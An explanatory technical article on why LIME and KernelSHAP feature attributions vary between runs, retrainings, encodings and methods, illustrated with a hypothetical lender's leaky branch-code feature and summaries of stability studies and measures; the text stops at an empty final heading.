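# Unstable explanations in model debugging and human-in-the-loop systems

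## What surrogate explanations are and why they vary

A machine-learning model turns a record, such as a loan application, into a prediction, such as the probability that the borrower will default. Many models combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, and people can't tell from these why one applicant scored 0.70 and another 0.20. To produce a surrogate explanation, a program makes altered copies of the record, runs the model on each copy and fits a much simpler model, usually a linear one, to the outputs. The simpler model gives each feature a number, called its attribution, for its contribution to that prediction. The best-known methods of this kind are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and KernelSHAP (one of the SHAP methods, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations). They need only the model's outputs, so they work on any model, and people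 apply them after training.

An explainer is a method together with its settings, so LIME with 5,000 altered copies and LIME with 500 are two different explainers. An explainer can give an attribution for every feature in the record, but people mostly read the top-k features, the k with the largest attributions in absolute value. This list may change if someone reruns the explainer on the same application, retrains the model on the same data, or groups ages into bands beforehand.

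### An engineer, a reviewer and a faulty model

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), a checklist for describing explanation methods, lists supporting a person's decision and debugging a model among the functions of an explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, makes much the same distinction between a doctor who has to trust one prediction enough to act on it and an engineer who has to trust a whole model enough to deploy it.

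In one medical dataset, the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome. A model that learns this correlation does well on the validation data, which contain the same leak, but fails on new patients. The problem doesn't show up in accuracy figures, but it is obvious from a list of attributions with "patient ID" near the top.

A hypothetical lender illustrates the same fault. It trains a default model on past loans with twelve fields per record, including income, savings, loan size, payment history, age and branch code. When borrowers fall behind, the lender often moves their accounts to one of a few branches that handle arrears, and the training table records the branch code after the move. Branch code therefore partly records the outcome the model is supposed to predict. The model learns to associate certain codes with default, and it appears excellent on held-out past loans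 because their codes were also recorded after any move. But those branches also take ordinary applications. A new applicant's code shows only where she applied, yet the model rates her as a higher risk if she applied at one of those branches.

The lender's engineer looks through attributions for many applications to find any field the model should not be using. The reviewer is a loan officer who sees one application, with a predicted default probability of 0.70 and the top three features, and must decide whether to accept the prediction. The officer has a reason to overrule the model if branch code ranks third, but if it ranks fourth, the officer sees only three legitimate financial reasons and has no cause for doubt.

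### How LIME works

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a model $f$ at a record $x$ as the simple model $g$ that solves

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g).$$

The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ near $x$, the weighting $\pi_x$ defines what counts as near, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of features. For tabular data, with the LIME package's documented defaults, the procedure is as follows.

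1. LIME sorts each numerical field into quartiles and generates 5,000 artificial applicants by drawing a quartile or category for every field. Alongside each one it keeps a row of ones and zeros $z'$, with a 1 wherever the artificial applicant shares the real applicant's quartile or category.
2. It runs the model on each artificial applicant and records the predicted probability $f(z)$. The model needs an actual income here, and a quartile is only a range, so LIME draws an income at random from within the range.
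3. It weights each artificial applicant by closeness to the real one, $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. The default $\sigma$ is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, about 2.6 for the lender.
4. It selects at most a set number of features (ten unless the user asks for fewer) and fits a linear model to the recorded probabilities by minimising $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z'))^2$. The original paper selected features with the lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero; the package now has several ways of selecting them and fits with ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients.
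5. It returns the coefficients, sorted by absolute value.

The ones and zeros determine what a coefficient means. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), which breaks surrogate explainers into modules, explains that the coefficient for income measures the effect of having an income inside the applicant's own quartile rather than outside it. If the user turns off the quartiles, the coefficient becomes a local slope, the change in predicted probability per standard deviation of income.

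Sokol and colleagues also located a source of randomness that earlier work had only noticed. It is the draw in step 2 that turns a quartile back into a number. The method therefore draws at random twice, once to generate the artificial applicants and once to fill in their values. The package does not fix a random seed unless the user supplies one.

A linear fit can also be poor. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local fidelity, meaning the explanation should match the model's behaviour close to $x$. They concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation where the model curves sharply even near $x$.

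### How KernelSHAP works

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. In game theory, the Shapley value divides a team's earnings among its members. Here the features are the team, and they divide the gap between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

The idea is easiest to follow in terms of orderings, which is how Lundberg and Lee put it in their earlier *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). Start from the average prediction, knowing nothing about the applicant. Reveal the applicant's fields one at a time and note how far the prediction moves as each field comes in. The size of a move can depend on which fields came before, so repeat this for every possible order and take the mean. A feature's Shapley value is its mean move:

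$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a coalition (the features already revealed), and $v(S)$ is the model's prediction given only those features. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

Suppose the lender's model had only two fields, branch code and income, and its average prediction was 0.20. Revealing branch code alone raises the prediction to 0.50, revealing income alone raises it to 0.30, and revealing both raises it to 0.70. Branch code adds 0.30 when it is revealed first and 0.40 when it is revealed second, so its attribution is the mean, 0.35. Income adds 0.10 when first and 0.20 when second, so its attribution is 0.15. The two attributions add up to 0.50, because Shapley values always sum to the difference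 between the prediction (0.70) and the average prediction (0.20).

A model can't run on a record with missing fields, so computing $v(S)$ requires a rule for filling them in. KernelSHAP keeps the applicant's values for the features in $S$, fills in the others from the background data (a sample of records, typically from the training table) and averages the model's output over the resulting records. It fills in the missing values without regard to the ones it keeps, so a 22-year-old applicant may be given the payment history of a 60-year-old. The attribution then depends partly on how the model behaves on people who could not exist. Lundberg and Lee start from a definition that accounts for dependence between features, then assume independence as a simplification.

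Twelve features give 4,096 coalitions and thirty give more than a billion, each averaged over all the background rows. KernelSHAP avoids most of that work with a regression:

1. It picks a set of coalitions.
2. It computes $v(S)$ for each of them with the background data.
3. It gives a coalition of $k$ features out of $M$ the weight $(M-1)\big/\bigl[\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)\bigr]$.
4. It fits a linear model to the values by weighted least squares, under the constraint that the attributions add up to the gap, and returns the coefficients.

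Lundberg and Lee proved that, with these weights and all coalitions included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. With twelve features, a coalition of one or eleven counts 252 times as much as a coalition of six. A single feature's effect is easiest to see at these extremes, where the feature is either almost alone or added to nearly all the others. LIME instead weights artificial applicants by their closeness to the real one, so those who share almost nothing with the real applicant count for little. Lundberg and Lee call LIME's choices heuristic and show that they do not in general recover the Shapley values.

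Chance enters through the coalitions and the background sample. According to the documentation of the SHAP library, the default number of model re-evaluations is 2,048 plus twice the number of features. With eleven features that covers every coalition except the empty and the full one, which the constraint already handles, and only the choice of background rows is left to chance. The lender's twelve features are just over the edge, with 2,072 evaluations for 4,094 coalitions. Since version 0.47 the library also keeps only ten features by default, so two of the lender's twelve fields would get an attribution of exactly zero. (An engineer who reads that zero as "the model ignores this field" has misread a setting.)

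### Four kinds of variation

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) survey LIME's variants in *Which LIME should I trust?* and group changes in the input, in the sampling, in the underlying model and between runs under "stability". They add that a reader cannot tell which of these made an explanation vary. The causes need separating because only some are errors.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Error of the explainer? |
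|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer noise | The explainer's random draws | Model, application, settings | Yes |
| Retraining variation | The training run | Training recipe, application, explainer | Not in itself; the models may really differ |
| Sensitivity to input or encoding | The application, slightly, or the form of its data | Trained model, explainer | Sometimes |
| Method disagreement | The method or its settings | Model, application | Sometimes; often the methods measure different things |

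Explainer noise is the clearest source of variation. For a given model, application and background distribution, the Shapley values are fixed, so any difference between two runs of KernelSHAP is sampling error. LIME's coefficients would likewise converge if the number of artificial applicants grew without limit. If branch code ranks third in one run and fifth in the next, the model has not changed, though the shift suggests that the features ranked around third have similar attributions. Fixing the seed makes the program print the same list every time, but that list still comes from one of many possible random samples.

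*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the background distribution as part of the quantity that SHAP estimates. With two random samples of 100 records from the lender's training table as backgrounds, SHAP estimates the same quantity, and the results differ by sampling noise. With a background of only approved borrowers, it estimates a different quantity, the applicant's distance from approved borrowers, so we should expect the attributions to change. Switching to that background is a change of settings and belongs with method disagreement.

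Variation between retrained models can reflect a real difference in how they make predictions. Training is partly random, for example in a neural network's starting weights or the order of the records, so two runs can reach the same accuracy while relying on different features. One version of the default model may rely heavily on branch code while another gets most of the same accuracy from payment history. A perfect explainer would return a different list for each model, and both lists would be correct, a possibility that Hwang and colleagues point out in the same paper. A reader would be wrong to treat one model's list as a fact about borrowers. In practice, a comparison of two retrained models also contains explainer noise unless someone takes steps to limit it.

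The third kind covers small changes to the application itself and changes in how the data represent it. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola want neighbouring inputs to have similar explanations, which they formalise as a limit on how fast attributions may change relative to the change in the input. *ExSum* (2022) gives a simple counterexample, a decision tree that splits at its root on whether one feature exceeds 3. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features, and a correct explainer has to report that difference. So if two nearly identical applicants get different top features, the cause may be an unstable explainer or a model that changes abruptly between them, and the attributions alone aren't enough to tell which.

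The way a feature is encoded can also change its explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender whose model wrongly rejects Ann, aged 30. With raw ages, SHAP gives age a high importance because 30 is low for that lender's data. The lender then recodes age as "under 50" or "50 and over" without changing the model. Age's importance shrinks because most people in the data are under 50, so Ann's age now looks ordinary.

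Whether that is an error depends on the method, as Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, showed by a short argument. KernelSHAP builds each artificial applicant by splicing fields from the real applicant with fields from a background record. Binning touches only the age field, so it makes no difference whether one bins before the splice or after it. With $q$ for the binning step and $B$ for the background data,

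$$\text{KernelSHAP}(f\circ q,\,x,\,B)=\text{KernelSHAP}(f,\,q(x),\,q(B)).$$

The left side is the model with binning placed in front of it, explained at the real applicant. The right side is the original model, explained at an applicant whose age is replaced by its bin's representative value, against a background with binned ages. In one of Patel's binning schemes, every age under 41.3 becomes 29.2, so KernelSHAP's explanation may be correct, but for a slightly different applicant. The equality fails for LIME because LIME samples and fits on raw ages while the model receives binned ones, so part of any change in the explanation may come from LIME itself.

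The most damaging way to encode a field like branch code is probably as a row of yes/no columns, one per branch, which is the form many models need. An explainer that works on those columns splits the attribution of branch code into as many pieces as there are branches, and perhaps no piece reaches the top three even though their sum would come first. Hwang, Bell and colleagues add the pieces back together. Patel keeps the encoding inside the model's pipeline, so the explainer never receives the encoded columns.

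The remaining source of variation is disagreement between methods, which can arise without noise, even for a linear model. If income has weight $w$ in such a model and the features are independent, the SHAP attribution of income is $w$ times the difference between the applicant's income and the average, by Lundberg and Lee's result for linear models. LIME without quartile binning returns roughly $w$, rescaled by the spread of incomes. For an applicant with exactly average income, SHAP therefore gives income zero, while LIME gives it the same coefficient as for every other applicant. Both are correct, because SHAP divides up the gap between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction, while LIME measures how the prediction would respond if income changed.

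*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) generalises this. It treats KernelSHAP as one case of a method defined by three choices: a class of simple models, a distribution of altered inputs and a measure of misfit. Changing any of these can change the explanation, as can changing the settings within one method. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, include the number of samples and their distance from the record among the sources of uncertainty in LIME. Nearby samples reflect the model's behaviour around this applicant, while distant ones bring in its behaviour across the whole table. A difference between two lists therefore does not show that either is wrong, though it can come from an error, such as a linear fit that misses the model's curvature.

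### Stable and faithful are different things

An explainer can be perfectly stable and still be useless, so low variation alone is not a good reason to prefer one. A program that prints "income, payment history, loan size" for every applicant would give the same result under every seed, after every retraining and in every encoding. But its output would never include branch code, so the engineer would never find the fault and the reviewer would never have grounds to overrule the model.

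Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, give the two properties separate definitions. Write $\Phi(f,x)$ for the list of attributions. Its sensitivity is the largest change in the list when the input moves by at most a small distance $r$:

$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\ \|\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\|.$$

Its infidelity is the mean squared gap between the change in output that the attributions imply and the change that the model actually makes, over substantial alterations $I$ of the input:

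$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi(f,x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\right].$$

The program that prints the same three fields scores a perfect zero on sensitivity, as any constant explanation does, because the sensitivity formula doesn't compare the explanation with the model's output. Infidelity measures this mismatch. Switching the branch code from an arrears branch to another one makes the model's output drop sharply, but a list that gives branch code no weight implies no drop.

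The two properties don't always conflict. Yeh and colleagues argue that averaging explanations over a small neighbourhood can reduce both sensitivity and infidelity, provided the averaging is moderate. *ExSum* maintains that a correct explainer must follow a jumpy model, but acknowledges that people find it harder to learn anything general from erratic explanations. Explanations that vary between runs can also be faithful on average. KernelSHAP estimates from few coalitions may scatter widely around the right value, in which case the mistake is relying on a single run.

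An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model makes its predictions. The lender's model relies on branch code, so a faithful explanation lists it among the top three reasons. A loan officer who sees it there may well conclude that the explainer has gone wrong, because branch code does not cause anyone to default. An explainer that replaced it with more sensible-looking reasons would be easier to believe, but it would hide the model's reliance on branch code, which both the engineer and the officer need to know about.

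## Measuring how much attributions vary

An engineer can find out how far chance alone changes an explanation by rerunning the explainer on the same model and the same application:

1. Fix the trained model, the application and every setting of the explainer.
2. Run the explainer several times, with a different seed each time. The seed should control everything that varies in ordinary use. If the live system draws a new background sample for each explanation, the test should too.
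3. Compare every pair of runs. Five runs make ten pairs.
4. Repeat for many applications, because some have much steadier explanations than others.

This measures explainer noise. To measure retraining variation, the engineer keeps the explainer's seed fixed and changes the training seed. Step 3 is the difficult one because there are many ways to compare two lists of attributions, and for the same pair of lists one measure can show near-perfect agreement while another shows almost none.

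### Comparing two runs by hand

Suppose the lender's model had only five fields, and two runs of KernelSHAP gave one applicant these attributions:

| Field | Run A | Rank in A | Run B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 | 1 |
| Income | 0.060 | 2 | 0.048 | 4 |
| Branch code | 0.055 | 3 | 0.047 | 5 |
| Savings | 0.050 | 4 | 0.056 | 3 |
| Loan size | 0.045 | 5 | 0.058 | 2 |

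The Euclidean distance treats each run as a point in space and measures the straight line between them:

$$\|\phi_A-\phi_B\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\phi_{A,i}-\phi_{B,i})^2}.$$

The five differences are 0, 0.012, 0.008, 0.006 and 0.013, so the distance between the runs is about 0.020. A's distance from zero is 0.226. The runs therefore differ by about 9%, which looks like good agreement.

The top-k Jaccard distance depends only on which features make the top k. If $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the two sets, it is

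$$1-\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{|A_k\cup B_k|}.$$

With $k=3$, run A lists payment history, income and branch code, while run B lists payment history, loan size and savings. They share one of five distinct features, so the distance is 0.8. For $k=3$, the only possible distances are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, for zero to three replaced features. Branch code, the field that should make the loan officer doubt the model, appears only in run A's list.

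Near-ties cause the gap between 9% and 0.8. In run A the four lower attributions are only 0.005 apart, and each moved by 0.006 to 0.013, which was enough to reorder them completely. Payment history leads by 0.14, so noise of this size could not change its rank.

Rank-biased overlap takes account of order as well as membership. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, proposed it for rankings that may be incomplete or share only some items, such as the results of two search engines. At each depth $j$, take the share $a_j$ of the top $j$ items that the two lists have in common, then average these shares with weights $w_j=(1-p)\,p^{j-1}$, which shrink by a factor $p$ at each step. Over $d$ places the weights add up to $1-p^d$. Two complete lists of the same $d$ features agree fully at depth $d$, so the remaining weight $p^d$ counts as agreement:

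$$\text{RBO}=p^{d}+\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_j\,a_j.$$

In the example, the shares at depths one to five are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 3/4 and 1. With $p=0.8$ the overlap is 0.81, so the distance is $1-0.81=0.19$. The distance is well below 0.8 because both lists have the same first item and agree fully at depth five. Corsi and Urbano (2024) explain in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* that a small $p$ puts most of the weight on the top of the list and a large $p$ spreads it out. They also warn that if a program breaks ties in a fixed order, tied items land in the same order in both lists and the similarity comes out too high. This matters for explainers that give many features an attribution of exactly zero.

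The mean pairwise change is a measure for a single feature. For feature $m$ over $N$ runs it is

$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\bigl|\phi_i^{(m)}-\phi_j^{(m)}\bigr|.$$

With two runs, this is the difference between them: 0.013 for loan size, 0.008 for branch code, and zero for payment history. It helps find which features make a list unstable.

The distinction between membership and size predates this work on SHAP. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) uses one index to measure whether repeated runs of LIME select the same features and another to measure whether those features get similar coefficients. It keeps the indices separate because either can be low while the other is high. Patel's binning of ages produced the opposite mismatch from the worked example. SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than explainer noise, but the top three features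 typically stayed the same.

### How often the top features change

The October 2026 version of Hwang and colleagues' study has the most detailed measurements of explainer noise in SHAP. They used four tabular datasets: German Credit (988 loan applicants, 16 features), Diabetes (392 patients, 8 features), ACS Income (45,960 people from a US census survey, 8 features) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers, 10 features). On each dataset, they trained five kinds of model, from a single decision tree to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables.

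Their dual-seed protocol uses one seed for training and another for the explainer, and varies one while holding the other fixed. To measure explainer noise, they explained every test record five times with the same model, using a new background of 100 training rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

For the FT-Transformer with randomly drawn backgrounds, the top three features differed in 24% to 30% of run pairs on three of the datasets and in 49% on Give Me Some Credit. Even the leading feature was often unsettled:

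| Dataset | Run pairs with different leading features | Records with more than one leading feature in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 67.7% |

Give Me Some Credit is the dataset most like the hypothetical lender's, because its task is to predict serious delinquency within two years. If two loan officers each ran this explainer once on the same borrower, they would see different main reasons about 43% of the time.

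All of that variation comes from the choice of background rows. KernelSHAP did not need to sample coalitions, because ten features give 1,024 coalitions and the explainer's budget was 1,024. A larger background reduces the variation, though the improvement was not steady at every intermediate size. With 1,600 rows, the top three features changed in 19% of pairs instead of 49%.

The figures also depend on how many features are compared. On German Credit, averaged over four ways of choosing the background, the top two features differed in 14% of pairs and the top five in 46%. On a heart-arrhythmia dataset with 278 features, with SHAP set to keep only ten per explanation, the top three differed in 78% to 84% of pairs.

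### What the random reference levels mean

A Jaccard distance of 0.5 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Hwang and colleagues therefore worked out how far apart two explanations would be under a random model, and counted the share of run pairs that exceeded that distance.

For rankings, the threshold comes from the Mallows model, which randomly reorders a common ranking. Each pair of features in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by $q$, so at $q=0.4$ a ranking with one such pair is 0.4 times as likely as the common ranking. The threshold is the lowest average distance between two rankings drawn from the model, with $q$ ranging from 0.3 to 0.5 and 20,000 pairs drawn for each value. On German Credit, the threshold for the top-3 Jaccard distance is 0.298. Replacing one of the three features gives a distance of 0.5, so any change in which features are in the top three exceeds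 the threshold.

For the Euclidean distance, they imagined a fixed total attribution $T$ divided at random among $d$ features, with a share $\rho$ going on average to the top $r$ of them. A number $\kappa$ sets how closely each division keeps to the average. With $c$ for the sum of the squares of the features' average shares, the typical distance between two such divisions is

$$T\sqrt{\frac{2(1-c)}{1+\kappa}},\qquad c=\frac{(1-\rho)^2}{d-r}+\frac{\rho^2}{r}.$$

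They set $T=0.4$ and $r$ to a third of the features. They varied $\rho$ from 0.6 to 0.8 and $\kappa$ from 5 to 15, and again took the lowest result. With backgrounds of 100 rows or more, at most 0.2% of run pairs exceeded $T$ in any configuration.

The authors call this contrast an illusion of stability, because someone who checks only the Euclidean distance would conclude that the explanations hardly vary. That is partly right, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. For a model with twelve features, the formula puts the Euclidean threshold at about 0.13, over six times the distance in the worked example. An explanation would have to change drastically to exceed it, whereas swapping one feature is enough to exceed the Jaccard threshold. How often the top features change is easier to interpret and doesn't depend on either random model.

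Hwang and colleagues call the thresholds yardsticks and state that they are neither confidence intervals nor tests with a known false-alarm rate. Exceeding a threshold is not evidence that a person was misled or that a decision was wrong.

The seed parameter also does not control all of KernelSHAP's internal randomness when the method samples coalitions, as it must with the 16 features of German Credit. Even with the whole training table as background, the top three features for the two neural networks on that dataset changed in roughly 9% to 13% of pairs for most ways of choosing the background. The German Credit figures therefore mix two sources of noise that the study can't separate.

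### Dataset size and confident predictions

On the two small datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did. On the two large ones, it generally changed them less, though there were exceptions for some kinds of model. The January version of the study, which had only three datasets, suggested that models trained on plenty of data settle into similar solutions, while 100 background rows are a crude summary of a large table. This is plausible, but the four datasets differ in many ways besides size, and the October version says that the comparison does not establish size as the cause. A lender with tens of thousands of past loans would still do well to rule out explainer noise before attributing unstable explanations to the training run.

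Hwang and colleagues found that top features were unstable even for confident predictions (at least 0.9 or at most 0.1). On Give Me Some Credit, several kinds of model had rankings that varied at least as much for confident predictions as for uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). The researchers suggest flat attributions as a possible reason. If a borrower's features all have small attributions of similar size, very little noise will reorder them.

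One German Credit applicant shows how bad this can get. The FT-Transformer gave a probability of 0.94 that the applicant was a bad risk, and five runs of KernelSHAP produced the following:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
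| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

Under the authors' illustrative rule, a feature belongs to the "stable core" if it ranks in the top three in at least four of the five runs. No feature met that rule for this applicant. This is an extreme case, as the median applicant in the same dataset had three features in the core. A reviewer could tell the two applicants apart from a report in this form, but not from a single list of three reasons.

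### Steady explanations from K-Means backgrounds

A common shortcut is to summarise the training table with K-Means, which groups records into clusters and represents each by its centre. Hwang and colleagues found that explanations varied much less between runs with 100 such centres than with 100 random rows. To check whether the steadier explanations were also more accurate, they computed reference explanations for the Diabetes and Give Me Some Credit datasets, using the entire training table as background. In many configurations, the K-Means explanations were further from this reference than those from random rows.

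The likely reason is that a cluster's centre is an average borrower, and a model's output for an average borrower can differ a lot from its average output for the real borrowers in the cluster. The centre may even have a combination of values that no real borrower has. Every run then makes much the same error, so comparing runs won't reveal it.

This comparison is less reliable for the neural networks because the authors computed the sampled and full-table explanations in separate runs. The model outputs implied by the two differed by as much as 0.216 on Give Me Some Credit, so part of the divergence may not come from K-Means. The tree models do not have this problem.

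Methods that choose real rows more carefully also had limits. With Compress Then Explain, which picks a representative subset, the leading feature still changed in 32.0% of pairs on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, down from 42.9%.

### Attribution separability

Comparing pairs of runs shows that a ranking changed, but it doesn't directly show which places in the ranking one can rely on. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, approach the problem from the other side. They run the explainer 50 times, estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution over those runs, and measure how much the distributions of two features overlap. If $p$ and $q$ are the two distributions, their distance is

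$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}.$$

The distance between two features is 0 when their attribution distributions coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. An explanation is "k-stable" if $k$ is the largest number for which every two of its top $k$ features are at least a chosen distance apart (0.9 in the paper).

They also derive what this requires in a simple case. If both distributions are bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and their centres are $\Delta$ apart, then

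$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting $d=0.9$ gives $\Delta\approx2.7\sigma$. Branch code and savings were 0.005 apart in run A of the worked example, so if that were the true gap, their order would count as reliable only if the standard deviation of each were below about 0.002.

Conti and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and two other explainers on 50 records from each of four datasets. With a random forest, SHAP's $k$ was at least as high as LIME's for every record in two of the datasets, and for 74% and 96% of records in the others. They kept the same background data throughout, and on two datasets SHAP's attributions were practically identical from run to run. SHAP was therefore steadier than LIME with a fixed background. The study did not test how much SHAP's attributions would change with a new background,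 so its results are compatible with the instability that Hwang and colleagues report when the background varies.

For readers who don't care about order, a variant of the measure requires only that each feature in the top $k$ be well separated from each feature outside it. On a dataset of customers who cancelled a service, LIME passed this test for about 30% of records using the top four features and about 60% using the top six. A longer list can be more reliable than a shorter one if it ends at a natural gap between attributions.

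The distance reflects differences in spread as well as order. Two features with the same average attribution can get a distance near 1 if one barely varies and the other varies widely, even though neither ranks above the other. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that the distance also doesn't measure faithfulness. Fixed, arbitrary attributions can get a perfect score, and a faithful explainer may score badly just because the true attributions are close together.

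### LIME on document images

For images, LIME divides the picture into regions, blanks out random combinations of them and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. Each region is a feature in the linear model, so someone has to choose how to divide the picture. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice matters for a neural network that sorts scanned documents into classes such as invoices, budgets and forms.

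They measured stability with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two complete rankings and is 1 when the order is identical and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. Between reruns on the same image, the mean correlation was:

| How the page was divided | Rank correlation between reruns |
|---|---|
| Quickshift (groups similar pixels) | 0.432 |
| SLIC (compact groups of similar pixels) | 0.792 |
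| Boxes around text, found by text recognition | 0.933 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 |

Much of the difference comes from the number of regions. As the grid combined with the text boxes became finer, the correlation fell from 0.875 with a single background region to 0.615 with a 30 × 10 grid. More regions mean more coefficients to estimate from the same number of altered images. The rankings behind the table's correlations therefore also differ greatly in length.

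The steadiest way of dividing the page was not the most faithful. The researchers restored the regions of a blank page in order of importance and tracked the classifier's confidence in its original answer. Average confidence was 0.764 with text boxes and 0.589 with the 4 × 4 grid, so the text boxes better identified the decisive parts of the page.

Many pages in this dataset carry an identification code that gives away their class, much like the patient ID in the medical data. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 images by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them. With SLIC regions, LIME ranked the code in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. SLIC tends to merge a small code with the blank paper around it. The comparison includes only pages where text boxes had already found the code, so it can't show how often SLIC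 would find one that the boxes missed. But an engineer who used SLIC on the 10 pages where the code ranked low would probably have overlooked the shortcut, however many times she reran the explainer.

### Choosing a measure that fits the reader

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) retrained several models that predict whether a shipment goes by air, and compared the SHAP rankings of all 47 features, averaged over 100 shipments, across 20 training runs. Logistic regression was the most stable by Spearman's correlation, at 0.917, against 0.76 to 0.79 for two models built from many decision trees. But the tree models were the most stable by overlap of the top five features, with Jaccard similarities of 0.76 and 0.80. Their rankings varied mostly among dozens of features that had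 almost no influence and that users would have no reason to read. The variation here came from retraining, but the choice of measure matters for other sources of variation too.

A long tail of minor fields can also hide instability. In the worked example, the Spearman correlation between runs A and B is 0.10. Adding seven minor fields that hold the same ranks, six to twelve, in both runs raises it to 0.94, although the top three differ as much as before.

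Burger, Walter and Le (2024) changed two words in a patient's description of heartburn and compared LIME's explanations before and after (*The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*). The similarity was 0.10 by Kendall's, a common measure based on order, 0.72 by Jaccard, and 0.90 by a version of Jaccard that gives more weight to important words. They conclude that a measure that is too sensitive exaggerates instability and one that is too coarse conceals it. For ranked words, *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) recommends rank-biased overlap because it gives more weight to the top positions and can handle lists of unequal length.

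No measure is best for every purpose, so the sensible starting point is what the person actually reads:

| What the person reads | Suitable measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The names of the top k features | How often the set changes, or top-k Jaccard distance | Order within the set |
| The main reason only | How often the leading feature changes | Everything below first place |
| A ranked list | Rank-biased overlap | The size of the attributions |
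| The attributions themselves | Mean pairwise change of each feature, beside its average attribution | Whether the order changes |
| Whether a suspect field appears | Share of runs with that field in the top k | All other fields |

The value of $k$ should be the number of features shown on the screen. Practitioners also tend to look for disagreement among these features. For rank-biased overlap, setting $p=1-1/k$ gives an average reading depth of $k$, so $p=2/3$ suits a list of three features.

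The most useful figure for the lender's officer is the share of runs in which branch code ranks in the top three. Five runs are too few to estimate it, because three appearances in five runs are compatible with a true share from about 15% to 95%. Thirty appearances in fifty runs narrow the range to between 45% and 74%. That is still wide, but it is enough to show that an officer who relies on a single run will often miss the fault.

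## Making the explainer more repeatable

If branch code reaches the top three in only 30 of 50 runs, the engineer can make the explainer more repeatable in several ways, ranging from a one-line code change to a new model. These methods reduce explainer noise but don't stop a retrained model from behaving differently.

### Fixing the seed

Setting a seed for LIME takes little effort. As long as the model and software version stay the same, a colleague can then reproduce a puzzling explanation, and the lender can regenerate the explanation a loan officer saw months ago. KernelSHAP takes more care because the engineer also has to save the background rows, and the seed parameter doesn't control every draw when the program samples coalitions.

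Fixing the seed does not reduce the noise in the explanations. If 60% of seeds put branch code in the top three, the engineer's choice of seed determines whether the officer sees it there, and the officer will keep seeing the same list until somebody changes the seed.

Fixing the background rows also gives every applicant the same sampling error. Suppose the arrears branches hold 10% of the training table but, by chance, only 4 of the 100 background rows. Branch code's attribution will then be too high for every applicant from those branches, and averaging over thousands of applicants won't cancel the error. A shared background does help when comparing two applicants, because much the same error affects both.

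### Computing Shapley values exactly

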